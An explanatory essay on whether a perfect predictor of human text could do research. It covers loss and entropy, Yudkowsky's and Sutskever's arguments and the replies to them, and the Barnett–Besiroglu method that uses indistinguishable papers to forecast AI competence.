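# Whether perfect prediction of human text implies the ability to do research

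## What perfect prediction and research mean here

A language model is a computer program that takes the words so far in a text and gives a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train large language models on a good part of what people have written and put online, including journal articles, textbooks, code and forum arguments written by researchers. Some people argue that a program could predict perfectly what researchers write only if it could do what researchers do, so a good enough predictor of human text could do research. Others think that a model of human text can never be more capable than the humans who wrote it. The forum essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* is a reply to that second view. Both arguments depend on what "perfect" and "research" mean, and people use both words loosely.

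### Tokens, base models and post-training

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are often split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model in their running example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and the rest to "your" and "that". To write, the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Low temperatures make the most probable tokens more likely, so at 0.5 the chance of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59.

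Training a language model resembles a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described in 1951. One player holds a passage of text, and the other guesses it piece by piece, hearing the right answer after each mistake. In training, the text is billions or trillions of tokens long. The model guesses the tokens, and software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the true tokens more probable. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

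A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model continued the sentence as if it came from the middle of a history book, describing an invented politician who resigned amid criticism and later entered Congress.

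Post-training covers everything that developers do to the model after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results that someone can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. The assistants that people use have been through all three stages. Developers increasingly look to post-training for new abilities, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report. This makes it harder to credit a finished system's achievements to text prediction.

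### Loss and entropy

Developers score prediction by its loss, and a lower loss is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin average this over all the tokens in a text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, one half gives a loss of one bit, and one in a thousand gives about ten bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

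Write *p* for the true probabilities of the possible next tokens, given the preceding text, and *q* for the model's. The expected loss, also called the cross-entropy, then splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here H(p, q) is the average of −log q(x) when the tokens x are drawn with their true probabilities p(x). H(p), the entropy of the text, is the average of −log p(x). The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)). It is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The identity follows from averaging both sides of −log q(x) = −log p(x) + log(p(x)/q(x)), which holds for every token.

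Suppose that the sentence "The treated plants grew ..." turns up many times in reports of greenhouse trials, that it always ends in "taller" or "shorter", and that nothing before it hints at which. Three times in four the word is "taller". The entropy is 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25), or 0.81 bits. Three predictors would score as follows:

| Predictor | Probability given to "taller" | Average loss, in bits | Excess over the entropy |
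|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Exactly right odds | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.86 |

The overconfident predictor favors the more likely word and is right three times in four, but its loss is higher than that of the predictor that assigns equal probabilities. Unwarranted certainty increases loss sharply, so training pushes a model towards probabilities that match how often each word comes next.

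The excess is the only part of the loss that a better model can remove. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) states that over a large body of text, no model's loss falls below the entropy. It also notes that a model's loss on real text is a single number that combines entropy and excess. Separating them requires another estimate of how uncertain the text is, which the paper would get from human readers. A training curve therefore doesn't show how far the model still is from perfect prediction. The loss does give an upper bound on the entropy, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses the loss of the best model so far as that bound.

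Text has entropy partly because a person could continue in several ways at most points in a passage, as *Know Your Limits* (2025) explains. A predictor may also be uncertain because it hasn't seen enough of the preceding text. In an example from *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), a scene is set in a bar, but a predictor that sees only the last few words can't tell, so it must allow for a three-course menu. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated how fast the uncertainty falls as the preceding text grows longer, using small models that they trained on machine-written short stories and on Wikipedia articles. At the rates they fitted, each doubling of the preceding text removes about a fifth (stories) or a sixth (Wikipedia) of the uncertainty that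 more text could still remove.

Entropy therefore always depends on the text the predictor has been given. The sentence about the plants is less uncertain for a predictor that has also seen the name of the treatment, and even less uncertain for one that has seen the gardener's notebook. Supplying preceding text, such as a title, an author's name or a date, is called conditioning. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides entropy into a part that richer context would resolve and a "subjective" part that no context would resolve.

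### Two senses of perfect prediction

A perfect predictor in the weaker sense gives every continuation its true probability given the preceding text, so its loss equals the entropy. We call this matching the distribution. A perfect predictor in the stronger sense assigns probability 1 to the words that actually come next, so its loss is zero. We call this foreseeing the text.

In the greenhouse example, the matching predictor gives "taller" a probability of 75 per cent every time. A foreseer predicts "taller" in the reports where the plants grew taller and "shorter" in the others. It gets below the 0.81 bits only because it has information that the preceding words don't contain, namely what happened in each greenhouse.

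A predictor that matches the distribution of human text would still almost never reproduce a particular long document. If a text carried one bit of entropy per token, the predictor would have about a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of generating a real 200-token abstract word for word. It would instead write another abstract of the same kind. Over many attempts, good findings, dull findings and mistakes would turn up as often as they do when people write.

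Matching can still be extremely hard. When the preceding text determines what comes next, the entropy is zero and the two senses coincide. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the best-known statement of the view that prediction demands more than imitation, gives an example. There is probably a list online in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor with exactly the right probabilities would have to factor each product, because the product determines the primes.

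In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a person makes up nonsense words, ending with "mongo". A vast mind that has heard the earlier words, and perhaps read everything the person ever posted, gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. If the choice was close to random, the true probability given the earlier syllables is tiny, and a predictor that matched it would give "mongo" the same tiny probability. Only a predictor that was part of the way to foreseeing the text would reach 20 per cent, and it would need a great deal of information about the speaker. The results sections of scientific papers, which the essay also mentions, fall somewhere in between. A methods section may narrow the outcome a good deal for a reader who knows the subject, but leave the measured numbers open. The essay uses all these cases to illustrate one point, so a reader can easily overlook that they require different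 things of a predictor.

Many disputes about prediction and research come from this kind of sliding between foreseeing and matching. Someone who says that a perfect predictor would know an experiment's result before anyone has run it is usually talking about foreseeing. Others reply, correctly, that text has an entropy no training can remove, but this doesn't settle what matching would require. People also slide in the other direction. A matching predictor would have to reproduce researchers' successes as well as their mistakes, each at the researchers' own rate. Some people infer from the mistakes alone that it would need no grasp of the subject, which doesn't follow.

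### The parts of research

"Doing research" covers several activities, and a person or a program can be good at some and poor at others. In the greenhouse example, a researcher first chooses a question, which means deciding that this treatment is worth a season's work when many others are not. The researcher then forms a hypothesis, such as that the treatment lengthens stems by speeding up cell division. The next step is to design an experiment with several doses and untreated plants for comparison, and to run it, which includes watering the plants. Interpreting the result means deciding whether the difference in height is more than chance and whether cell division explains it. Checking may mean repeating the trial or asking a sceptical colleague to look for mistakes. The researcher then writes up the work. In mathematics, finding a proof replaces the experiment, and a computer can do some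 of the checking.

These parts of research differ in how much they involve text. Writing up results consists of producing text. Researchers choose questions largely in their heads and in conversation, and a published article seldom lists the questions its authors dropped. A language model can write instructions for an experiment, but running it takes instruments and time, including the time plants need to grow. Skilled people at the bench also use a fair amount of tacit knowledge that they never write down.

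Researchers can also test the parts of research separately, though success on one part may be little evidence of ability on the others. If a model correctly guesses the findings of studies it can't have seen, that is some evidence that it can form hypotheses and judge what an experiment will show, but little evidence that it would have thought of the studies. A fluent paper is evidence that a model can write up research, and is evidence of the other abilities only to the extent that its content holds up when someone checks it.

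### The argument in premises

With these terms, the argument from prediction to research runs:

1. Research causes researchers' text. What they write depends on what they asked, tried, saw and concluded.
2. Predicting an effect well requires modelling its cause.
3. A model of research can be run to do research.

From these it follows that a good enough predictor of researchers' text can do research.

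Few people would deny that research causes the text, but it is unclear how much of the research the text records. The evidence comes from studies of how scientists record their work, including what articles leave out, what notebooks keep, and what passes only from person to person.

The argument depends on the claim that predicting text well requires a model of what caused it, and on how well the model has to predict. In theory, one can work out what matching the distribution of human text would require in the limit. Measurements of training loss help with the more practical question of how much a model gains by getting the research-like parts of text right. If it gains little, training hardly pushes it to get them right, whatever perfect prediction would require. The training goal also doesn't determine how the model makes its predictions. Controlled experiments help because the experimenter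 knows in advance what caused the data, as with the games of chess players of known strength or the orbits of planets, and can look for that cause in the trained model. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), compares training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction without making either the subject of every human thought. On this account, prediction shaped the model, but one has to investigate separately what goes on inside it.

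Whether a model of research can be used to do research is a separate question that people often skip. A matching predictor that continues the heading "Results" will produce plausible numbers whether or not anyone has measured anything. Someone who wants true and new results has to find a way to get them from the predictor, perhaps by conditioning it on a better researcher than any who exists or by connecting it to real instruments. The relevant evidence includes attempts at such prompting, experiments in which models trained only on text from before a chosen year are prompted for later discoveries, and forecasts of unpublished studies.

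AI systems that carry out research in 2026 are the most direct evidence that the conclusion can come true. They are the least direct evidence for the argument, because post-training also shaped them, often with rewards for correct proofs and working code. A reviewer commenting on Yudkowsky's essay called the question of a pure text predictor "academic in 2024", because developers were by then training models on so much besides human text. When such a system proves a theorem, it shows that a program that began as a text predictor can do that part of research. Researchers can learn how much of the ability came from predicting text only by comparing the system with its own base model or with models that were trained differently.

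## The argument that predicting researchers requires modelling their research

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a short version of the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had suggested that training a model to predict the next token might let it match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that to predict the next token well, a model has to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In his view, a model can compress the statistical regularities in text only by working out what in the world produces them. Since text is largely produced by people, he argued, a model could also deduce their thoughts, feelings and ideas.

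Sutskever also suggested that such a model could guess what an imaginary person of far greater ability would do, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He qualified that extrapolation but not his claim about understanding, although the word "well" in that claim leaves open how good the prediction has to be. A model that has learned only that "cough" and "fever" often occur together predicts medical text better than one that hasn't, but it understands almost nothing about disease. Sutskever expected a descendant of ChatGPT to offer researchers fruitful ideas, but didn't think this would let them solve problems they couldn't solve before.

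By November 2025 Sutskever was running a new company, SSI. He still described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text" in another interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. But he now emphasised how poorly models learn from that data, saying they generalise "dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. The supply of text is finite, and he doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform what models can do.

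Sutskever's 2023 and 2025 interviews are compatible, because the first was about what it takes to predict well and the second was about how far training gets. Much of the dispute over whether prediction implies the ability to do research comes from treating these as the same question.

### Yudkowsky's examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took up Sutskever's idea in April 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He credits Sutskever with the remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". Yudkowsky argues, mostly through examples, that predicting text can require more intelligence than its writers had.

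The list of products, each followed by its two prime factors, is the clearest example because the loss can be calculated. Suppose whoever made the list picked the primes at random, each with 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits. About one in 355 numbers of that size is prime, so there are roughly 2⁵¹¹/355, or 2⁵⁰², primes to choose from. A predictor that can't factor has almost no basis for favouring one over another, so it gives the true prime a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰², a loss of about 500 bits. A predictor that can factor can narrow the first prime to two candidates, so it loses at most one bit, or none if the smaller prime always comes first. The second prime adds no loss for either predictor if it can do long division.

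A similar example in the essay is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A person can make a realistic entry by picking a text, computing its hash and writing the hash first. Because the hash comes first, the predictor has to recover the text from it.

Both examples depend on the order of the text. If the list gave the primes before the product, the predictor would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi made the general point in a comment on the essay that texts often describe outcomes before the events that led to them, so a predictor may have to work backwards where the writer worked forwards.

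Order also matters when predicting the results section of a scientific paper, the example closest to research. Most papers state their main finding in the abstract, and some in the title, so a predictor usually has the main result before it reaches the results section. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the usual reason for thinking results are hard to predict: "If humans could do this they wouldn't have needed to run the experiment". That difficulty comes earlier, when the predictor has to produce the abstract from only a title, some names and perhaps a date. After the abstract, it has to infer which methods would have led to the finding.

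Even when the result is still open, the commenter's remark is true only of foreseeing the text. A predictor that matches the distribution still needs the right odds. In the greenhouse trial, it would have to judge from the treatment, species and dose how likely the plants are to grow taller. Researchers make the same judgement when they decide whether a trial is worth a season's work, so getting the odds right across many trials would be a research ability, though a lesser one than knowing the results.

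Yudkowsky also points out that people write some texts over hours or days, whereas a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, perhaps 200 steps in a row for GPT-4. A person can spend an hour on a rap battle, but a model with low loss would have to anticipate the rhymes on the fly. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the model gets a new pass for every token and, during training, reads the finished text up to that point, so it never has to compose the whole piece. But some single tokens depend on long work. When a paper reports the result of a week's calculation as one number, the model has to predict it without first writing out any working. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at reasoning in several steps unless they could think out loud, and finished text seldom includes the intermediate steps that would let them do so.

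*Process vs. Product*, a blog post on why general AI is not yet close, draws the opposite lesson from the same fact. It argues that models learn "The Destination, Not The Journey" from finished text. Yudkowsky's point is about what low loss would require, but the small number of steps is also a reason to expect that a model won't achieve low loss.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is an author who makes mistakes. Training rewards a model for predicting the mistakes, which takes more than being prone to them. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make, and who can perform them on stage without being error-prone herself. Suppose the gardener in the greenhouse trial always forgets to subtract the height of the pot. To predict the published heights, a model has to account for both the rough heights of the plants and the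 gardener's habit. But if the gardener once typed 43 for 34, nothing in the earlier text points to the slip. A model that matches the distribution would give such slips a small probability everywhere, and would need no special information about the gardener to do so.

Yudkowsky concludes from these cases that the training task is harder than being a human, and calls this "naked mathematical truth". He adds that it would be surprising if models that solved such a task thought like people. Someone can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like flint, and Yudkowsky thinks a predictor of people likewise need not work like a person.

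### What writes the text

Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Nardo argues that what people write depends on everything they interact with, so it is better to think of the whole universe as the author, with humans as "the bits of the universe that touch the keyboard". This answers the objection that a model can predict human text without knowing things that nobody knows, such as the genome of the next pandemic virus or proofs too hard for anyone to find, because they aren't in the text.

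Nardo's example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If people post many games between copies of Stockfish, a model must play at about Stockfish's level to predict the moves well, even though people typed them in. In research, nature takes the place of Stockfish. An experimenter who reports that the treated plants grew taller is copying down what the plants did, and need not know why.

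Training on results that somebody already knows could still teach a model to predict unknown ones. The model first has to predict each result without having seen it, and its loss is lower if it can work the result out from the preceding text. A general method of doing this would also apply to experiments that nobody has run, although merely memorising each result would not help with them.

In 2026, the newsletter AGI Friday restated the argument in *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, using an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that no doctor understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor records both. A model can predict the fever with some success by associating coughs with fevers. According to the newsletter, a network that keeps improving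 at such predictions will eventually contain a theory of the disease.

How soon that point comes depends on how much the theory reduces the model's loss. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with a cough develop a fever. A model that uses only this frequency has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the outcome. Suppose also that half the patients spent a long time near bats, and that 95 per cent of these develop a fever, against 45 per cent of the others. If the case histories show which group each patient belongs to, a model that uses this information has an average loss of 0.64 bits. The gain is about a quarter of a bit per patient, compared with 500 bits for each entry in the list of primes.

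A model could also gain that quarter of a bit from a table of two frequencies, without knowing how bats pass on the disease. A theory helps more when a patient has a combination of features that no earlier case history had, because then there are no frequencies to look up. The example therefore supports the claim that better prediction requires knowing more about what caused the text, but gives less support to the claim that the model must know the cause as a medical researcher would want to.

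### Replies to Yudkowsky

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* the day after it appeared, agreeing that the training task doesn't limit a model to human intelligence but disputing parts of the reasoning, above all the comparison between that task and being human. Kulveit argued that human brains also try to predict the signals from their senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. As an example, Kulveit described a friend who had helped to analyse the collisions behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which requires a brain that can model the output of an enormous number of collisions as recorded by a complicated set of detectors. Kulveit argued that, with unlimited resources, predicting either the senses or the internet would amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood.

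Astral Codex Ten makes the same comparison between models and brains, drawing on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience. If the comparison is right, the difficulty of the task can't explain how people and models differ. Kulveit attributed the difference to the data they receive, how they are built and the limits on their computation. Later in 2023, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit added that language models lack a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the effects. This matters for research because experimenters act on the world to see what happens.

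Kulveit's more damaging point is that a model with limited computation has to use it where it reduces the loss most. Working out which nonsense word someone will make up next would waste computation, and Kulveit places a mind that could do so in the realm of "weird and incomprehensible Gods". Predicting someone's random errors is like predicting lottery numbers. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to run through the process that led to them, so the predictor is again doing something like imitation.

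A 2024 review of the essay accused it of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the training task is harder than the task of being a human. The modest claim, which Yudkowsky made in the comments, is that being human isn't enough to solve the training task. The reviewer accepted the modest claim but rejected the bold one, because being a human is also a task at which people could always do better. The reviewer also thought that a task's greater difficulty gives no reason to expect an inhuman way of thinking, which depends instead on how the task differs from being human.

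*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* shows that the modest claim requires little. People who guessed next tokens in this experiment did consistently worse than even a 12-layer model of about the size and quality of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series. So being human isn't enough to match even a small, weak model at this task. One reason is that the loss counts every token equally. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care about the name of the country, but the model's score depends just as much on predicting "rainy". A model can therefore do better than people on the training objective while being far worse at anything resembling research.

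Other commenters defended the essay by reading it more narrowly. One wrote that training on text is harder than being human only in the sense that playing chess or computing digits of pi is. Human ability isn't the best possible, the commenter argued, so there is no reason to expect a system trained for the task to end up exactly as competent as a person. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. On this reading, the essay argues only that the objective keeps rewarding greater ability after a model reaches the human level, which Kulveit and the 2024 reviewer both accept.

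Predicting experts can require understanding their field without rewarding a model for outperforming them. A commenter called titotal imagined a model trained only on chess games between humans. It would keep improving at predicting the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and would need a deep understanding of chess, but the chess engine Stockfish would still beat it easily. In positions where Carlsen tends to blunder, a model that predicted the best move would have a higher loss than one that predicted the blunder. Similarly, a model trained on mathematicians' papers benefits from knowing which arguments they will find, including bad ones. The training objective rewards exceeding human ability when the text records facts its authors didn't control, such as the outcome of an experiment, but when the text records the authors' own choices, the objective rewards superhuman knowledge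 of the authors.

### From what the objective rewards to what training achieves

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, used a game to illustrate the gap between what a system is rewarded for and what it can do. Two people play rock-paper-scissors, and one of them sees the other's move in advance, encrypted with the widely used RSA method. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained to play that wins a third of its games is guessing, so we can't infer anything about its ability from the difficulty of perfect play.

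The list of primes leads to the same problem. One defender of Yudkowsky said the essay was about the "loss gradient" of the task at the human level. Strictly speaking, the gradient is a measure of how small changes to the model's internal numbers would change the loss. On 512-bit primes, a factoring method that is halfway to working leaves the loss at about 500 bits. The objective would reward the ability to factor, but there may be no series of small changes that leads towards that ability and lowers the loss along the way. If the list appears repeatedly in the training text, the model can also reduce its loss by memorising the entries.

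The reward is also small when averaged over all the training text. If the lists online held a thousand such entries, a model that learned to factor would save about half a million bits. Over ten trillion tokens, the average loss would fall by 0.00000005 bits per token. Almost any improvement in ordinary vocabulary or grammar would lower the loss more, and Kulveit's argument from economy implies that a model of limited size would make those improvements first.

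A model may also be unable to do the computation in the steps available to it. Theorems about predictions that no efficient program can make address this possibility. Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* allows for this. It claims only that the fact that people typed the text doesn't rule out a model learning superhuman chess, not that a model will learn it.

In easier cases, training does produce models that track the cause behind the text. Astral Codex Ten describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line will break. The cause is the width of the page, which the text never states. The researchers found that the model keeps track of how many characters the current line contains and compares this with the expected length, using a geometrical method that no one designed. A rough estimate of the width already improves the predictions, and a better estimate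 improves them further, so training can reach the ability through small changes. Line breaks are also far more common in text than lists of large primes.

Research ability probably lies somewhere between line breaks and factoring. Some of it improves in small steps that help predict many texts, such as learning which treatments make plants grow or which steps a proof may take. Other parts may improve prediction only when a long chain of reasoning is entirely correct. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's examples how much of research ability is of each kind, because he chose them to show how hard prediction can get.

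A model could also acquire the ability in more than one way. Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking "in order to" predict what people would say or "via" predicting it. One test is to ask a model how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second answer is better, part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take, which help the model for the same reason they help people. Christiano expects that a predictor close to the limit would not need to copy these steps, but that AI will change the world long before predictors get that close. A model that does research by copying researchers' reasoning would support the conclusion that prediction leads to research, though it would be more like Yudkowsky's imitator than his predictor.

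People who think that human text limits a model to human ability assume that predicting a text takes no more ability than writing it, but the list of primes is a counterexample. Yudkowsky, Nardo and AGI Friday support the premise that predicting an effect well requires modelling its cause, but they don't show that training makes models predict well enough for the premise to apply to research. Kulveit's economy argument for the opposing side is also incomplete. A limited model would plausibly ignore nonsense words and typing errors, but it doesn't follow that it would neglect scientific reasoning, which helps predict far more text. To find out, we would need to know how many bits such reasoning saves and how much of the model's capacity it takes to learn.

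The argument assumes that a model of research can be run to do research, and Yudkowsky's actress analogy does not settle whether this is true. The actress may be much cleverer than the person she plays, but her task is to play that person. Similarly, a model that understood the new disease better than the doctors would still have to continue their case histories as they would have written them.

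## Whether papers indistinguishable from human papers would prove competence

Sutskever and Yudkowsky did not say how well a model would have to predict researchers' text before it could do research. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, a report for the research institute Epoch, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how low a model's loss must be before a skilled reader can no longer tell its papers from human ones. They then assume that a model with that loss is at least as competent as the people it imitates.

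They state this premise as "indistinguishability implies competence". Barnett argued in a forum post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, that if the model were worse than people in some way, a judge could use the difference to tell its output from theirs, so if no judge can do that, the model isn't worse. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea. They also give the example of a model that writes long, new code bases like those on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If its programs compile and work as often as the human ones, the model has learned to program, at least in a functional sense.

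A competent model need not be indistinguishable from a human, since a program can play Go extremely well in a style that no person would use. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat their number as an upper bound. A model that reached it would be competent, but developers might find an easier way to build one.

A commenter on Barnett's post objected that a low loss can't mark human-level performance, because people are so poor at guessing the next token. Barnett replied that the method depends only on whether a judge can tell the model's long outputs from human ones, not on how well people guess tokens.

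### How much text a judge needs

Suppose a judge starts at even odds and reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the true probabilities *p* of each next token in human text and the model's probabilities *q*. By Bayes' rule, each token *x* adds log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) to this judge's log-odds that a person wrote the text.

In the greenhouse reports, people write "taller" three times in four, and the undecided predictor gives it a probability of one half. When the judge reads "taller", the log-odds of a human author rise by ln(0.75/0.5), or 0.41 nats. When the judge reads "shorter", they fall by ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.69 nats. If a person wrote the reports, the average change is 0.75 × 0.41 − 0.25 × 0.69, or 0.13 nats. This equals 0.19 bits, which is the undecided predictor's excess loss. On human text, the judge's log-odds always rise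 by the model's excess loss per token, on average, because both quantities are the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over that text.

Suppose the judge stops at 90 per cent confidence, when the odds reach nine to one either way. The log-odds are then ln 9, or 2.20 nats, in one direction or the other. A judge who is 90 per cent confident is right nine times in ten, so the average evidence in the right direction at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. Dividing by the evidence per token gives the average number of tokens the judge has to read:

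tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / excess loss per token

Barnett and Besiroglu adapt this result from the theory of sequential tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. If a model has an excess loss of 0.1 nats per token, an ideal judge can distinguish its text from human text in about 18 tokens, roughly a sentence.

Human readers need much more text than the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's log-odds move in the same direction as the ideal judge's, but more slowly by a constant factor. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal would need about 880 tokens to identify the same model. For a 10,000-token paper to pass as human with that judge, the model's excess loss would have to fall to 1.76 × 50 / 10,000, or about 0.009 nats per token.

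| Judge | Tokens needed at an excess of 0.1 nats | Excess at which the judge needs 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 18 | 0.00018 |
| 10 times slower | 176 | 0.0018 |
| 50 times slower | 880 | 0.0088 |
| 250 times slower | 4,400 | 0.044 |

It isn't clear which row describes a trained scientist. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text word by word and signal when they were 90 per cent sure of its source. They would be rewarded for speed and for judging their confidence accurately. Without such data, Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* used an internal poll. The median guess was a factor of 53, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290.

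Barnett and Besiroglu used the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model to a given excess loss. DeepMind researchers fitted this formula to the losses of several hundred language models. It adds a constant representing the entropy to two terms representing the excess, which shrink as the model and its training text grow. For the Chinchilla model, the excess is about a quarter of a nat per token. By the same formula, reducing it to 0.009 nats would take roughly two billion times as much computation as training Chinchilla did. That falls within Barnett's central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ arithmetic operations, which assumes the training methods of 2022.

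The commenter also objected that the constant is only the loss that this kind of model, trained in this way, would approach in the limit. Barnett accepted that it may lie above the true entropy, partly because models see a limited amount of preceding text. If the constant were 0.1 nats too high, the judge who is 50 times slower would distinguish even an infinitely large model's text from human text within about 880 tokens.

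Epoch AI has since combined the method with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast when AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median in its current table is 2029, but Epoch AI doesn't present this as its authors' overall view.

### What a slow judge misses

An excess of 0.0088 nats per token adds up to 88 nats over a 10,000-token paper. Suppose the paper reports the result of a week's calculation as a three-digit number, and that the methods section determines the number. A model that can't do the calculation, and so gives all thousand possibilities equal probability, loses 6.9 nats on that number. The model could guess a dozen such numbers in every paper and stay within the 88 nats, but a reader who redid one of the calculations would almost certainly find an error.

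The length of a finished paper is therefore a poor measure of the work behind it. Barnett suggested that the most complex reasoning in research might take about as much text as an average paper, which he put at 3,000 to 10,000 words. A commenter doubted this, pointing out that equations that describe reality tend to be short, even though finding one requires keeping many things in mind. In the calculation above, likewise, a week's work adds only one number to the text.

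Requiring the model to pass over a longer text makes the test stricter. Epoch AI's poll put the necessary length between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. At 222,000 tokens, the slower judge still allows 88 nats in total, but these are spread over the equivalent of 22 papers. That leaves about 4 nats per paper, less than the loss from one blind guess. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method, also suggests that a model might have to fool the judge over more than a single paper.

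The assumption of a constant slowdown is also doubtful. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publishing it, but found this assumption irritating. People who knew they were slow could correct for it, and Sempere suspected that they also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. Sempere also worried about models whose output is nearly always indistinguishable from a person's but occasionally contains an obvious giveaway, such as a badly drawn hand in a picture.

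Suppose a model matches human text except that, on average once every thousand tokens, it writes something no person would write. Its excess loss is 0.001 nats per token, far below the 0.009 limit. By the formula, the slower judge would have to read 88,000 tokens to catch it. But a 10,000-token paper would contain about ten of these oddities, and a reader who knew what to look for would find one after about a thousand tokens.

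The formula fails here because training measures loss on human text, where the oddities never occur, while the judge reads the model's own text. If p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's, evidence against the model accumulates in its own text at the rate KL(q‖p). Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation distinguishes this rate from KL(p‖q), but the scaling law estimates only KL(p‖q). The two rates are nearly equal when the model's probabilities are close to the true ones for every token, but they can be very different when the model sometimes writes things that people never do.

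Invented references are one such sign, but only for readers who look them up. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a project from idea to finished paper, and one of its papers passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. Scientific American lists invented references, duplicated figures and a lack of rigour among the system's problems. Reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to accept, not whether a person wrote it. But passing a test of whether papers can be told apart from human ones also depends on how carefully the judges read, as well as on the quality of the work.

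### Typical papers and important ones

The commenter who questioned the scaling law argued that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so they aren't samples from the existing distribution of papers. A model could pass the test by restating what people already know. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that the aim was to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, and that copying the training text exactly was irrelevant. Barnett added that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, already wrote new poems.

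Barnett could have given a stronger reply. Almost every paper in the training text added something to earlier work. A model that matched the distribution of human papers, given everything published so far, would have to write papers that add something as often as people do.

But important papers are rare, so a judge who reads one paper, or even forty, learns almost nothing about whether a model can write them. Suppose one human paper in a thousand is important, and a model writes important papers a hundredth as often as people do but otherwise matches human writing perfectly. An ideal judge would have to read about 1,900 of the model's papers to be 90 per cent sure that a model wrote them.

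Sempere describes a stricter test, in which a judge needs several papers to tell the model from a talented scientist. Passing it would be better evidence of research ability, but the scaling law can't show when a model will do so, because the law describes average loss on internet text of all kinds.

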